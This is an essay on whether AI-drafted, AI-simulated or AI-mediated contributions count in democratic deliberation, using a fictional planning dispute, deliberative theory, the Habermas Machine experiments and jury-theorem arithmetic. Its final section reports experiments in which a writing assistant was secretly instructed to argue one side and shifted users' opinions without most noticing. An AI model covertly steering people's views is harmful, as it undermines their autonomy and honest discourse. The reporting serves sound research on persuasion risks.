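In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Of the panellists who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming before they received any information, and 59.2% did after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues used the records of real respondents to build 498 agents for each of six models, then put the agents through a shorter version of the process. Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of the agents favoured resuming at the start. By the end, a majority favoured halting construction in every model, so a government relying on any of them would have got the opposite answer from the one its citizens gave. The agents traded reasons and switched sides in their debates, but the totals were much the same when each agent talked only to itself.

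Nobody gave these agents a mandate that could later be withdrawn. The respondents answered a survey, and other people later used their answers to make characters who argued about nuclear power. The respondents may never learn that they have been portrayed. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that officials should not simulate a population without its participation. They say communities should not only see the results but also help choose the scenarios and the outcomes measured. Someone other than the body that commissioned the simulation should check it, and those affected should have a formal way to contest it.

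Errors are harder to notice with a simulation than with a delegate. Jang and colleagues found errors because they had good surveys and a real panel to compare with. A council that simulates its residents because it cannot afford to ask them has nothing to check the result against. Luo and colleagues add that historical records on marginalised groups often reflect discriminatory policies, so a simulation can match the records and still misdescribe the people. Once a simulated finding is in the official file, later models may use it as their baseline.

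Opinion polls also represent millions of people who never authorised them, and few people think that makes polls illegitimate. But a poll reports what actual members of the public said when asked. They could refuse or complain about the question, and statisticians can estimate how far a random sample is likely to be out. A simulated resident has no such tie to anyone on Mill Lane. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) takes a more defensible approach, reconstructing political viewpoints from elected representatives' public actions without using data from citizens. Those representatives have mandates of their own and are well placed to object if a model gets them wrong.

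Simulations may still be useful for finding arguments, as Jang and colleagues suggest, though they have no benchmark for this use yet. If a simulated parent points out that the Mill Lane plan has no pavement on the north side, an officer can go and check. The point is just as useful if no real parent has raised it, provided nobody records it as a parent's objection.

### Could an AI speak on its own behalf?

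Delegates and simulations speak in the name of human beings, but an AI system might also send the council a comment in its own name. Whether that comment should be heard as a member's voice depends on who belongs to the people, the group entitled to govern itself through democratic decisions.

Democratic theorists mostly choose between including everyone whose interests a decision affects and including everyone subject to the law. Political theorists who have applied both principles to AI conclude that neither is enough alone, because each relies on unstated assumptions about what kind of being is in question.

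Laws on AI affect AI systems. A system built to pursue a goal has interests in a thin sense, since things can help or hinder its pursuit of that goal. But trees and viruses also have interests in this sense, so the principle cannot count every interest. One proposal is to count only the interests of beings that can form and pursue plans for their own lives. This would exclude young children and some people with intellectual disabilities, whose interests plainly matter. The theorists therefore prefer to ask whether a being can have conscious experiences. On that test, an AI system has a claim only if it is conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out whether it is.

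It is harder to say whether chatbots are subject to the law. If that only requires legal personhood, a parliament could make chatbots part of the people by passing an act, since legal systems in New Zealand and India have already given rivers that status. A stricter version also requires the ability to comply with the law, including rules that are vague or conflict with one another. This looks like less of an obstacle as language models get better at interpreting legal texts. The strictest version requires the ability to recognise the law as legitimate and follow it for that reason, not merely to avoid a penalty. That takes moral judgement, and a model's claim to respect the law is poor evidence of it, because developers can train a model to say that or the opposite.

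The theorists conclude that members need both something at stake and the ability to take part. A machine that could suffer but not reason about politics would be in the position of an animal, whose interests others ought to consider and speak for. If a machine reasoned very well about politics but experienced nothing, it could be a good adviser, but it would have no stake of its own.

A future system might meet both conditions. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, owned by a fictional company, OpenMind. Emma has to live under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or sign contracts, and the company keeps her from developing political views because they might annoy customers. The paper argues that this wrongfully disenfranchises her. If Emma's mind is as described, the argument is hard to reject. Even then,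 a company that can shape Emma's opinions, and perhaps run a thousand copies of her, could use her to promote its own views. Officials would need some way to tell her views from the company's before they could give her an equal say.

If Emma existed, we should ask whether legitimacy requires public discourse to be authored by members, rather than by humans. For now, an official who receives a comment in an AI system's own name should look for the person or company that operates the system and treat them as the principal. Lawmakers can also define who counts as a member of the public for a given procedure, as a California statute does. The official can still judge the comment's arguments on their merits, but should not add it to the tally of residents who wrote in.

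## Apply the deliberative account

Suppose the planning officer for Mill Lane receives an unsigned comment, apparently AI-drafted, and cannot trace it to anyone. It says the new junction would sit just past a bend, where drivers coming from the bridge could not see it. This is clearly a reason, and it may well be correct. But the deliberative account requires an exchange of reasons, and it is less clear that one has taken place when no sender can be found.

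### Citizens as authors of the law

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the account its most influential form. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he proposed the discourse principle, under which a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. He used "discourse" to mean a discussion open to anyone with something relevant to contribute, in which people may question any claim and only the better argument decides the matter.

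Law raises a further problem, because the state enforces it even against people who voted the other way. Habermas answered that citizens can accept law as more than force if they can see themselves as its authors as well as its subjects. Habermas (1998) similarly described moral norms as ones people make for themselves by convincing one another. Lafont explains in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?* that a wise ruler could make laws that are good for the people, but under self-rule the people, as authors, also decide what is good for them.

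"Author" has an unusual sense here, since hardly any citizen has written a clause of a statute, and Habermas did not expect them to. Bohman observes in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State* that Habermas built radical democratic principles into an account of constitutional institutions instead of defending direct participation. In Habermas's "two-track" model, people form opinions informally, in the media, in associations and in conversation, while parliaments and courts make the binding decisions and have to stay open to those opinions. Citizens author a planning law because they can take part in the discussion that shapes it. If they can author a law that officials worded, they can presumably author a letter that a chatbot worded, so Habermas's principle does not support the wording reading of the title question.

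His theory of communication is more demanding. Habermas held that anyone who tries to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that what they say is true, that the norms they rely on are right and that they mean it sincerely. Listeners may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker owes them a response. Suppose a resident writes that building 40 homes will make the school run dangerous, that children's safety should come before housing targets, and that she is frightened for her son. A councillor can ask for traffic figures, or reply that families without homes matter too. The councillor can also doubt that she is frightened, but argument cannot settle that doubt. Habermas thought people show sincerity by acting consistently with what they say, so a resident who speeds past the school would struggle to convince others of her fear.

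AI drafting affects the three claims differently. A chatbot can find traffic figures for the resident to check, and it can express a principle she already holds. But if it adds that she lies awake worrying, only she knows whether that is true, and she may have skimmed the sentence. People who use AI to write to their council should therefore check sentences about their own feelings and experiences most carefully.

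### Cohen's ideal procedure

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen asked what a discussion would have to be like for its results to be legitimate. The ideal procedure that Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, describes has four features:

- **Freedom.** Only the results of the deliberation bind the participants, and they can act on those results.
- **Reasons.** Participants give reasons for their proposals, and nothing but the strength of those reasons settles the outcome.
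- **Equality.** Everyone may make and criticise proposals, and differences in wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute.
- **Consensus as the aim.** Participants look for reasons that persuade everyone. If they fail, they vote.

Cohen judges a decision's legitimacy by whether free and equal people, persuaded by reasons alone, could have agreed to it. The reasons must therefore be ones that others could accept. A resident may object because they want a quiet road, but that gives a family on the housing waiting list no reason to agree. The resident has to find a reason the family would also recognise, such as children's safety. Cohen expected this search to change what people want, since they may fail to find a reason that persuades others.

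A chatbot can spoil this effect by giving a public-spirited reason, in seconds, to a resident who still only wants a quiet road. The reason is no worse for coming from a chatbot, but the resident has not had to consider the scheme from anyone else's point of view.

Cohen meant the procedure as a model for real institutions, which always fall short of it. Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes his view that gross inequalities of power undermine any confidence that joint reasoning will prevail. His example is a firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere, and so has little reason to accept the outcome of a debate about labour standards. AI help narrows the gap in writing skill between a resident and a developer's planning consultants, but it doesn't affect the developer's ability to take the 40 homes to the next district.

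### Reasons or relationships

These texts support two views of the unsigned comment about the junction.

On the reasons view, legitimacy depends on which reasons people air and whether the decision can be defended against them. Cohen's test is whether people could agree to a decision, so it doesn't require that anyone actually has. Habermas even located popular sovereignty in "subjectless" forms of communication. If this view is right, the comment counts in full whether a traffic engineer or a language model worded it.

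On the relationship view, legitimacy depends on how people treat one another. Anyone who gives another person a reason invites a challenge and accepts a duty to respond to it. Habermas insisted that nobody can work out alone what everyone could accept, and that the people affected have to hold real discussions. By "subjectless" he meant that no single body speaks as the people, which does not imply that messages have no speakers. Cohen, too, wanted citizens to be able to see that the terms they live under result from their own deliberation. On this view the comment, like a crack in a bridge, gives the officer a good reason to call an engineer, but it is not a contribution to the debate.

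The reasons view would allow an officer to ask a model for every serious objection to the Mill Lane scheme, answer each one in writing and cancel the consultation. The model's list might well be better than the residents' own, but the residents would still have a complaint, because nobody asked them. Feofanov (2026), in *The Synthetic Public*, uses the term "epistemic erosion" for the process by which citizens lose their place as the main sources of political meaning. A defender of the reasons view can reply that residents know things that models do not, such as the near miss outside the school in March. But that only makes residents useful informants, and the council would need them less as its other sources improved.

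The relationship view seems to have the opposite fault of dismissing good arguments because of where they came from. People have also argued well anonymously. In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed US constitution under the shared name "Publius", and readers could judge the essays without knowing who wrote them. But Publius also responded to objections, so critics had somebody to argue with.

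The council can use a good argument from a machine if an official adopts it. If the officer visits the bend, finds that drivers cannot see the junction and says so in the report to councillors, the objection now has a person who will defend it. But the council cannot cite the original comment as evidence that residents took part. The relationship view is the better reading of the account because it explains what is wrong with cancelling the consultation and still lets a machine's argument influence the decision.

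### Humans who stand in for the machine

Monti reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether language models can make Habermas's three claims, to truth, rightness and sincerity. Monti argues that models' claims to truth derive from the texts they learned from, because they have no experience of the world to test them against. Rightness depends on relationships between people who share a social world, and sincerity on actions that match a speaker's inner states. Part of this 2024 argument is out of date, because models can now search for evidence and run their own calculations, and many of them act as well as write. But an agent that sends emails still doesn't live among the people it writes to, and nobody knows whether it has inner states for its actions to match.

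Readers notice none of this, because they understand a text by asking what reasons its author had, and they read AI-generated text as if it had such an author. Monti thinks people can supply what is missing. A resident can compare the chatbot's suggestions with her own knowledge of Mill Lane, keep the ones that hold up and stand behind them as the model's "moral proxy". Without such a person, the text becomes what Monti calls "rogue discourse", which influences a debate although nobody in it is responsible for what was said.

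Monti argues that people who bring an AI-written text into a debate should disclose that AI wrote it, identify themselves, and be ready to respond when others challenge its claims. Disclosure matters most in formal procedures such as lawmaking, where the legitimacy of the result depends on citizens being co-authors of the law. The people who speak should therefore broadly correspond to the people the law will affect.

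Monti thinks the sender of such a text shares responsibility for it with the AI's developers and others, whereas a writer would bear all of it. This is reasonable for assigning blame for an invented statistic. It is less helpful to a clerk who wants to know why a resident objects to the junction, because no developer can answer that. The duty to respond therefore has to fall on the person who sent the letter, even if others share the blame.

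### Deferring and being heard

The deliberative account expects citizens to do much of the work that people now hand to AI, such as reading, summarising and forming a view. Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) gives the fullest argument against letting others do this work for them. She criticises proposals to let experts, or small panels of randomly chosen citizens, decide for everybody. Panel members hear evidence, argue and often change their minds. The rest of the public does none of this and may still hold the views that the panel began with. Lafont argues that if the panel's decision binds them anyway, they have to defer blindly, with no way to check or contest the reasoning, and so cannot see themselves as authors of the decision.

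Lafont accepts that everybody relies on other people's judgement about most things, as the neighbour on night shifts does when he has no time to study junction capacity. She considers reliance blind only when people have no control over those they rely on, and a member of a wildlife charity can question its claims or leave. She also thinks citizens' panels can usefully provoke wider debate. By the same test, a resident may use an AI summary that links to the planning documents, because she can check it and complain. But if the council adopts a system's forecast of what the residents of Mill Lane would conclude if they had time to think, it requires them to defer blindly, even if the forecast is accurate.

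The political theorist Mary Scudder argues in *Beyond Empathy and Inclusion* (2020) that letting people speak achieves little if nobody considers what they say. She calls that consideration "uptake". A council can give a resident's argument uptake and still reject it. Scudder does not think empathy can replace listening, because officials who imagine how a resident feels may stop hearing what she says. Officials who consult simulated residents run the same risk.

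Councils that use AI to cope with the volume of letters also have a duty of uptake. Suppose a chatbot writes a letter that the resident does not read, and the council's software summarises it for an officer who reads only the summary. The file would record a response even though nobody had spoken or listened. Software that groups 900 letters by argument, so that an officer can read the best example of each, would increase uptake.

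### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, in *Science*) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind used to test how far a machine can help people reach agreement. It works like a mediator who sees each party in private and then proposes a text that all of them might accept. A round takes about 15 minutes.

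1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate "group statements" from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, the voting rule that the Habermolt website also uses, and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
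4. The members themselves rank these statements, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
5. The system drafts and selects again with the criticisms in hand. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. They never spoke or wrote to one another.

### What the experiments found

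The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom the researchers recruited through a crowdsourcing website. To compare the system with human mediators, they randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to write statements, trained them, and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The margin is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but did not rate them significantly differently on summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

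Criticism improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time. People might simply favour whatever they see last, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further test in which some statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

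Using the machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores zero. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their scores did not change, but this comparison is limited because they could not reply to one another. None of the groups discussed a question together, so the experiments do not show whether the machine does better than an ordinary discussion.

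The treatment of minorities was mixed. Where members disagreed at the start, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. An analysis of the wording found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to the minority's size, and that this weight rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

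Finally, 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK took part in an online citizens' assembly that met for an hour a week for three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, and the machine does not check facts, so the participants' final views were not the considered judgements that a full citizens' assembly tries to produce.

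### What has followed

Most later work has tried to involve more people. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and others start from what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of combining mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation. They suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could check the statement at each stage for views that nobody had expressed, which would be hard to do with a single statement based on 1,000 opinions.

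*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* also identifies several risks. In very large groups, a system that seeks approval may settle on short, bland statements. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English, so the simulated election may represent them less well. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Participants may also exaggerate their opinions to move the statement toward their views, though the experiments gave them little reason to.

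Low and colleagues built Habermolt to address a different limit of the Habermas Machine, which still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Sending an AI delegate removes that burden, but it also removes most of the deliberating. Some people may also avoid AI-facilitated deliberation altogether. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study tested their reactions to the idea, not the quality of what such a system produces.

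### Is it enough to endorse a machine's wording?

For some purposes, endorsing a statement is enough to make it one's own. People sign petitions that others wrote, and the participants in these experiments did more than sign. They supplied the opinions, criticised a draft and chose between versions. In two-thirds of cases, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. A person who endorses such a statement has adopted it, even though software wrote the words.

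Endorsement shows less about whether people exchanged reasons. Participants gave their reasons to a machine, which produced a text for the group. If a parent on Mill Lane writes that the crossing frightens her, the next draft may read "some of us are concerned about road safety". Her neighbours can approve that sentence without knowing who is frightened or asking her why. Her point received weight, but it is doubtful that it received uptake in Scudder's sense. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design simplifies deliberation and gives humans a secondary role. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the relational side of democratic participation.

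Private mediation has some advantages. Nobody can shout the parent down, and she may write more frankly than she would speak in a village hall. Her neighbours do read a statement that reflects her criticism, and some of them change their minds. The machine could serve deliberation well if the group then met to discuss the statement.

Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe's point is that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. This is a good defence of some statements, but the system still selects the text it predicts people will like, so it may pass over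 an unpopular argument that people need to hear.

Five participants, or 200, also cannot endorse anything on behalf of people who were not there. Tessler and others describe the machine's statements as proposals that people may refine, approve or reject. A council treats a statement as a proposal when it publishes it and invites objections. If the council treats the statement as the settled will of the district, residents who did not take part have to defer blindly, as Lafont warns.

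### Assistance without substitution

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help people deliberate without forming conclusions for them. It may translate, summarise, moderate or ask questions. They distinguish AI that finds consensus among statements people have written from AI that generates a consensus statement, as the Habermas Machine does. The second kind risks replacing the participants' own work.

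Their reason is close to Cohen's. Deliberation is valuable partly because it changes the people who do it, so AI should reduce the effort of finding information but not the effort of thinking it over. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot asked people to spell out arguments for their own position and added no information. The participants' positions became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives rather than because their arguments improved. In another experiment, AI suggestions for rephrasing messages improved conversations between political opponents without changing their views on policy.

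Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, makes a similar distinction. He defends what he calls literary technologies, which translate, summarise and help people formulate what they think, and dismisses much of the rest as an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys.

The distinction between discovering and generating is less sharp than it sounds. A platform that only displays its users' statements must still decide which ones to show to whom, and which few represent the whole. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that each choice requires a definition of fair representation, and that there is more than one. Enríquez and colleagues themselves report that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views.

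Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, reject the project more broadly. They argue that treating technology as the remedy for democracy's problems distracts from mass politics and leaves the political economy of AI unquestioned. On Mill Lane, a residents' association that can campaign, negotiate and vote out councillors may do more for equality than a better discussion platform. This is a fair warning about priorities, but it isn't a reason for a council to refuse translation to a resident who needs it.

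Enríquez and colleagues are right about what is at stake, but a better test than who wrote the sentences is whether people still have to answer one another after the software has done its part. If residents argue over an AI-written statement at a public meeting and amend it, the software has assisted them. But it has replaced them if it picks a statement that a resident wrote and the council adopts that statement the same night.

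### What counts at each level of AI involvement

The table applies both views to the five versions of the resident's letter, from corrected grammar to unsupervised sending.

| Level of AI involvement | If reasons are what matter | If the relationship between citizens is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corrects the grammar | Counts | Counts |
| 2. Rewrites the resident's notes | Counts | Counts, if any feelings and experiences in it are really the resident's |
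| 3. Drafts from a one-line position | Counts, including points the resident could not have made | Counts as far as the resident can defend it, or will look into a challenge |
| 4. Chooses the position | Counts | Counts if the resident considered the position and found it persuasive |
| 5. Sends without review | Counts if the argument is relevant | **Does not count** until a person adopts it |

The deliberative account supports the use of AI at levels 1 and 2. Cohen's procedure requires that people have an equal chance to contribute, and residents who write poorly or in a second language lack that chance without help. Monti makes the same point about people with disabilities or little training in argument.

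Clerks should apply the condition at level 3 leniently. A resident who replies "I don't know how they measure capacity, but I queue there every morning" has met it, because she has said which part of the letter she can vouch for. The officer can check the rest of the letter like any other tip. The Habermas Machine's group statements also belong at this level, because the system drafts them from positions that participants hold, and the participants then criticise the drafts and choose among them.

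The concern at level 4 is that the resident may never have weighed the other side. The deliberative account allows people to take a position from somebody else. A chatbot that offers flood risk as a reason to object could just as easily set out the case for the homes, and a resident who has read both has a much better claim to have deliberated.

A letter at level 5 has a principal but no speaker. The clerk can send the resident the letter and ask whether she stands by it. If she reads it and says yes, it counts from then on.

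## Apply the epistemic account

A letter can be right about a junction even if nobody has read it, so on the epistemic account the council can use it without first finding out whether the resident stands by it. The quality of decisions is what matters on this account, so AI drafting is a problem only if it makes bad decisions more likely. Whether it does depends on why we would expect a large public with little time for politics to make good decisions.

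### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the oldest answer in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, which is a little above one half, and voters make their mistakes independently. Condorcet's jury theorem is that the majority then becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

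For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

and adding this up for every *k* above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a group of 11 is right 63% of the time, a group of 101 about 84%, and a group of 1,001 about 99.9%. Tossing a slightly biased coin works the same way: ten tosses may not reveal the bias, but a thousand almost certainly will. The arithmetic is just as powerful in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is right about once in a thousand decisions.

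Independence is the weakest assumption. People who never speak to each other still read the same newspapers and see the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong together. Suppose everyone on Mill Lane relies on the developer's transport assessment, and the surveyor measured visibility from the wrong side of the bend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters' judgements may still be independent once we hold shared evidence fixed. But if that evidence is misleading, each voter is probably wrong, which breaks the assumption that voters are better than chance.

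Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore defend a more modest theorem in *Jury Theorems*. It allows voters to do worse than chance on some questions, as long as they do better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they do worse by that margin. Larger groups are still more reliable, but even a very large group is right only about as often as the shared evidence points to the right answer.

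Voters also differ in competence, and adding much less competent people to a group can make its majority less reliable. Some critics raise a more basic objection, that political questions have no correct answers. That is plausible for how much a town should value quiet streets against new homes, but less so for whether drivers can see the junction. Most planning decisions involve both kinds of question.

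### Hong, Page and Landemore on diversity

Condorcet's voters choose between options they are given. Finding good options is a separate task, and it may help to have people who think differently from one another. Lu Hong and Scott Page tested this idea with a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

Hong and Page arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value. A "problem solver" was a list of three step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. From its starting point, that solver checked the value 12 points ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then tried 4, then 13, and so on until none of the three steps led to a higher value. In a team, other members carried on from wherever one got stuck. A team of ten picked at random from the 6,840 possible solvers did better than a team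 of the ten best. Hong and Page attributed this to the best solvers being similar to each other and so getting stuck in the same places. They also published a theorem, which Page later called "diversity trumps ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that the Hong-Page theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails and that all the solvers together always succeed, so its conclusion does little more than restate its assumptions. When she reran the simulation with teams as diverse as possible, they did worse than the typical random team, which suggests that randomness, not diversity, produced the original result. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, adds that the theorem's "best" team consists of identical copies of one solver, who by assumption achieve no more together than one does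 alone. Romaniega also constructed a rival theorem, with similar assumptions, in which ability trumps diversity.

The idea still has some support. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* identifies conditions under which random groups should be more varied than expert groups, such as when a problem has many dead ends and many possible approaches. Experiments with people have had mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, the prediction held when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people tackled an abstract statistical problem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reasonably concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

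The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases a case for democracy on diversity in the article *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012) and the book *Democratic Reason* (2013). Landemore argues in the article that the quality of collective decisions depends more on differences in how people see problems than on how able each person is. Nobody can know which problems a country will face, so nobody can choose the right experts in advance. Including everyone on equal terms brings in as many ways of seeing a problem as possible. People share these perspectives in deliberation, then settle remaining disagreements by majority vote. Landemore concludes that democracy is likely to make better decisions than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator.

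This argument relies on Hong and Page's theorem, so the objections to that theorem weaken it. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* also proves that votes between two options cannot satisfy the theorem's assumptions. But a more ordinary version of Landemore's claim does not need the theorem. A parent who walks to school along Mill Lane knows things that a planning consultant does not, and a council that hears from both is less likely to miss something. That is good evidence for consulting widely, but not for concluding that everyone together outperforms the experts.

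### Estlund's more modest standard

The philosopher David Estlund sets a weaker requirement. His theory, epistemic proceduralism, holds that a decision is legitimate because of the procedure that produced it, even when the decision is mistaken, much as a fair trial's verdict can bind people when the jury got it wrong. Fairness alone is not enough, since a coin toss is also fair. The procedure must also do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that people could justify in terms acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, meaning those whose objections deserve to count.

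The last condition prevents the theory from giving power to whoever knows most. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from "you know better" to "you should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and people ruled by experts can object that nobody has proved to them that the experts are superior. The same reply applies to an AI system that predicts a policy's effects better than voters do. Its accuracy would be a reason to consult it, but not to let it decide.

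### What authorship can change

Who words an argument is not part of any of these theories. Who wrote a letter matters only because the way people produce letters affects three things that good decisions depend on: information, diversity and independence. Information includes facts such as the near miss outside the school in March. Diversity is the range of ways people see a problem, which AI could widen by helping more people take part or narrow by giving them all the same ideas. Independence is the extent to which people's mistakes are separate, so that they cancel out instead of adding up.

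A chatbot can improve one of these while damaging another. If it gives 900 residents a correct fact about junction capacity, all of them know more, but if it gives them all the same false claim, a council that hears it 900 times may take the repetition as confirmation.

### One shared source

Shared mistakes can make a majority much less reliable. Suppose that 30% of the 1,001 voters, who are each right 55% of the time, copy the judgement of one source that is also right 55% of the time. Each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is now right only about 55% of the time, down from 99.9%.

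To see why, let *f* be the share of voters who follow the source. When the source is wrong, all its followers are wrong, so the only correct votes come from the others. These make up (1 − f)p of all votes. The majority is therefore likely to be wrong once

(1 − f)p < 1/2, that is, once f > 1 − 1/(2p).

When *p* is 0.55, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Among 1,001 voters, about 91 followers of a wrong source are enough to give the wrong side an even chance of winning, and a few dozen more make the wrong result very likely. The threshold rises with voters' competence, reaching about 29% at *p* = 0.7. Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the threshold result to Boland's 1989 work on "opinion leaders".

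The table gives the results for 1,001 voters who are right 55% of the time when they judge for themselves.

| Share following the source | Majority right when the source is wrong | Majority right overall, if the source is right 55% of the time | Majority right overall, if the source is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 37% | 72% | 94% |
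| 30% | Almost never | 55% | 90% |

The most unsettling result is in the last column, where the source is right 90% of the time. It is far more accurate than any of the voters, so each person who follows it improves their own chance of being right. Yet when 30% of voters follow it, the majority is less likely to be right than if everyone had relied on their own judgement.

It helps if people follow different sources. If the same 300 followers divide equally between ten sources, each right 55% of the time and each making its own mistakes, the majority is right about 84% of the time instead of 55%. So the number of AI systems that people consult matters only if the systems err independently, since ten chatbots that make the same mistakes have the same effect as one.

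A majority that follows a source that is right 55% of the time does better than chance, so it would pass the first part of Estlund's test. It would have more trouble with the second part, because an election in which voters draw on separate sources is equally fair and much more reliable. People could also reasonably refuse to accept a procedure whose results depend on one company's model.

### When a shared source helps

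Once enough people follow the same source, the majority is right about as often as the source is. Sharing a source therefore helps whenever it is more reliable than the majority would be without it, which can easily happen in a small group. On a planning committee of 11 councillors who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time. If three of them follow a source that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time.

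A good source can also correct an error shared by a large group. Suppose a false rumour about flooding leaves each of the 1,001 voters with a 45% chance of being right. Their majority is almost always wrong, but if 30% follow the source that is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right about 90% of the time.

AI may do the most good by improving people's judgment without deciding for them. If clear summaries of the planning documents raise each person's accuracy from 51% to 55%, and people's mistakes stay independent of one another, the chance that a majority of 1,001 people is right rises from 74% to 99.9%. This would require people to use the summaries to question their own views instead of copying a conclusion from them.

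Real voters never have the independence that the 99.9% figure assumes. They followed newspapers, parties and neighbours long before chatbots, so it is more practical to compare an AI system with the sources it replaces. A voter who switches from a misleading leaflet to an accurate chatbot improves the electorate's judgment. But if people who used to read different local newspapers now all ask the same model, they may be better informed individually but worse at correcting each other.

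### Do writing assistants change what people think?

How far AI systems act as a shared source depends on how often people adopt their views. The first large experiment on political writing used GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. Two others saw suggested continuations from the model whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue to one group that social media was good, and to the other that it was bad.

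Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the assistant affected even those who took their time, so laziness does not fully explain the effect. Most participants did not notice the bias, and among those whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

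One weakness of the experiment was that Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their earlier opinions only after the writing task. The same Cornell group fixed this in a follow-up published in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a second experiment with 1,097 people and GPT-4, in which the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand. Views moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not shift.

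Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text, and that telling people before or afterwards that the AI was biased made no difference. A council that advises residents to be careful with chatbots should therefore not expect the advice to have much effect.

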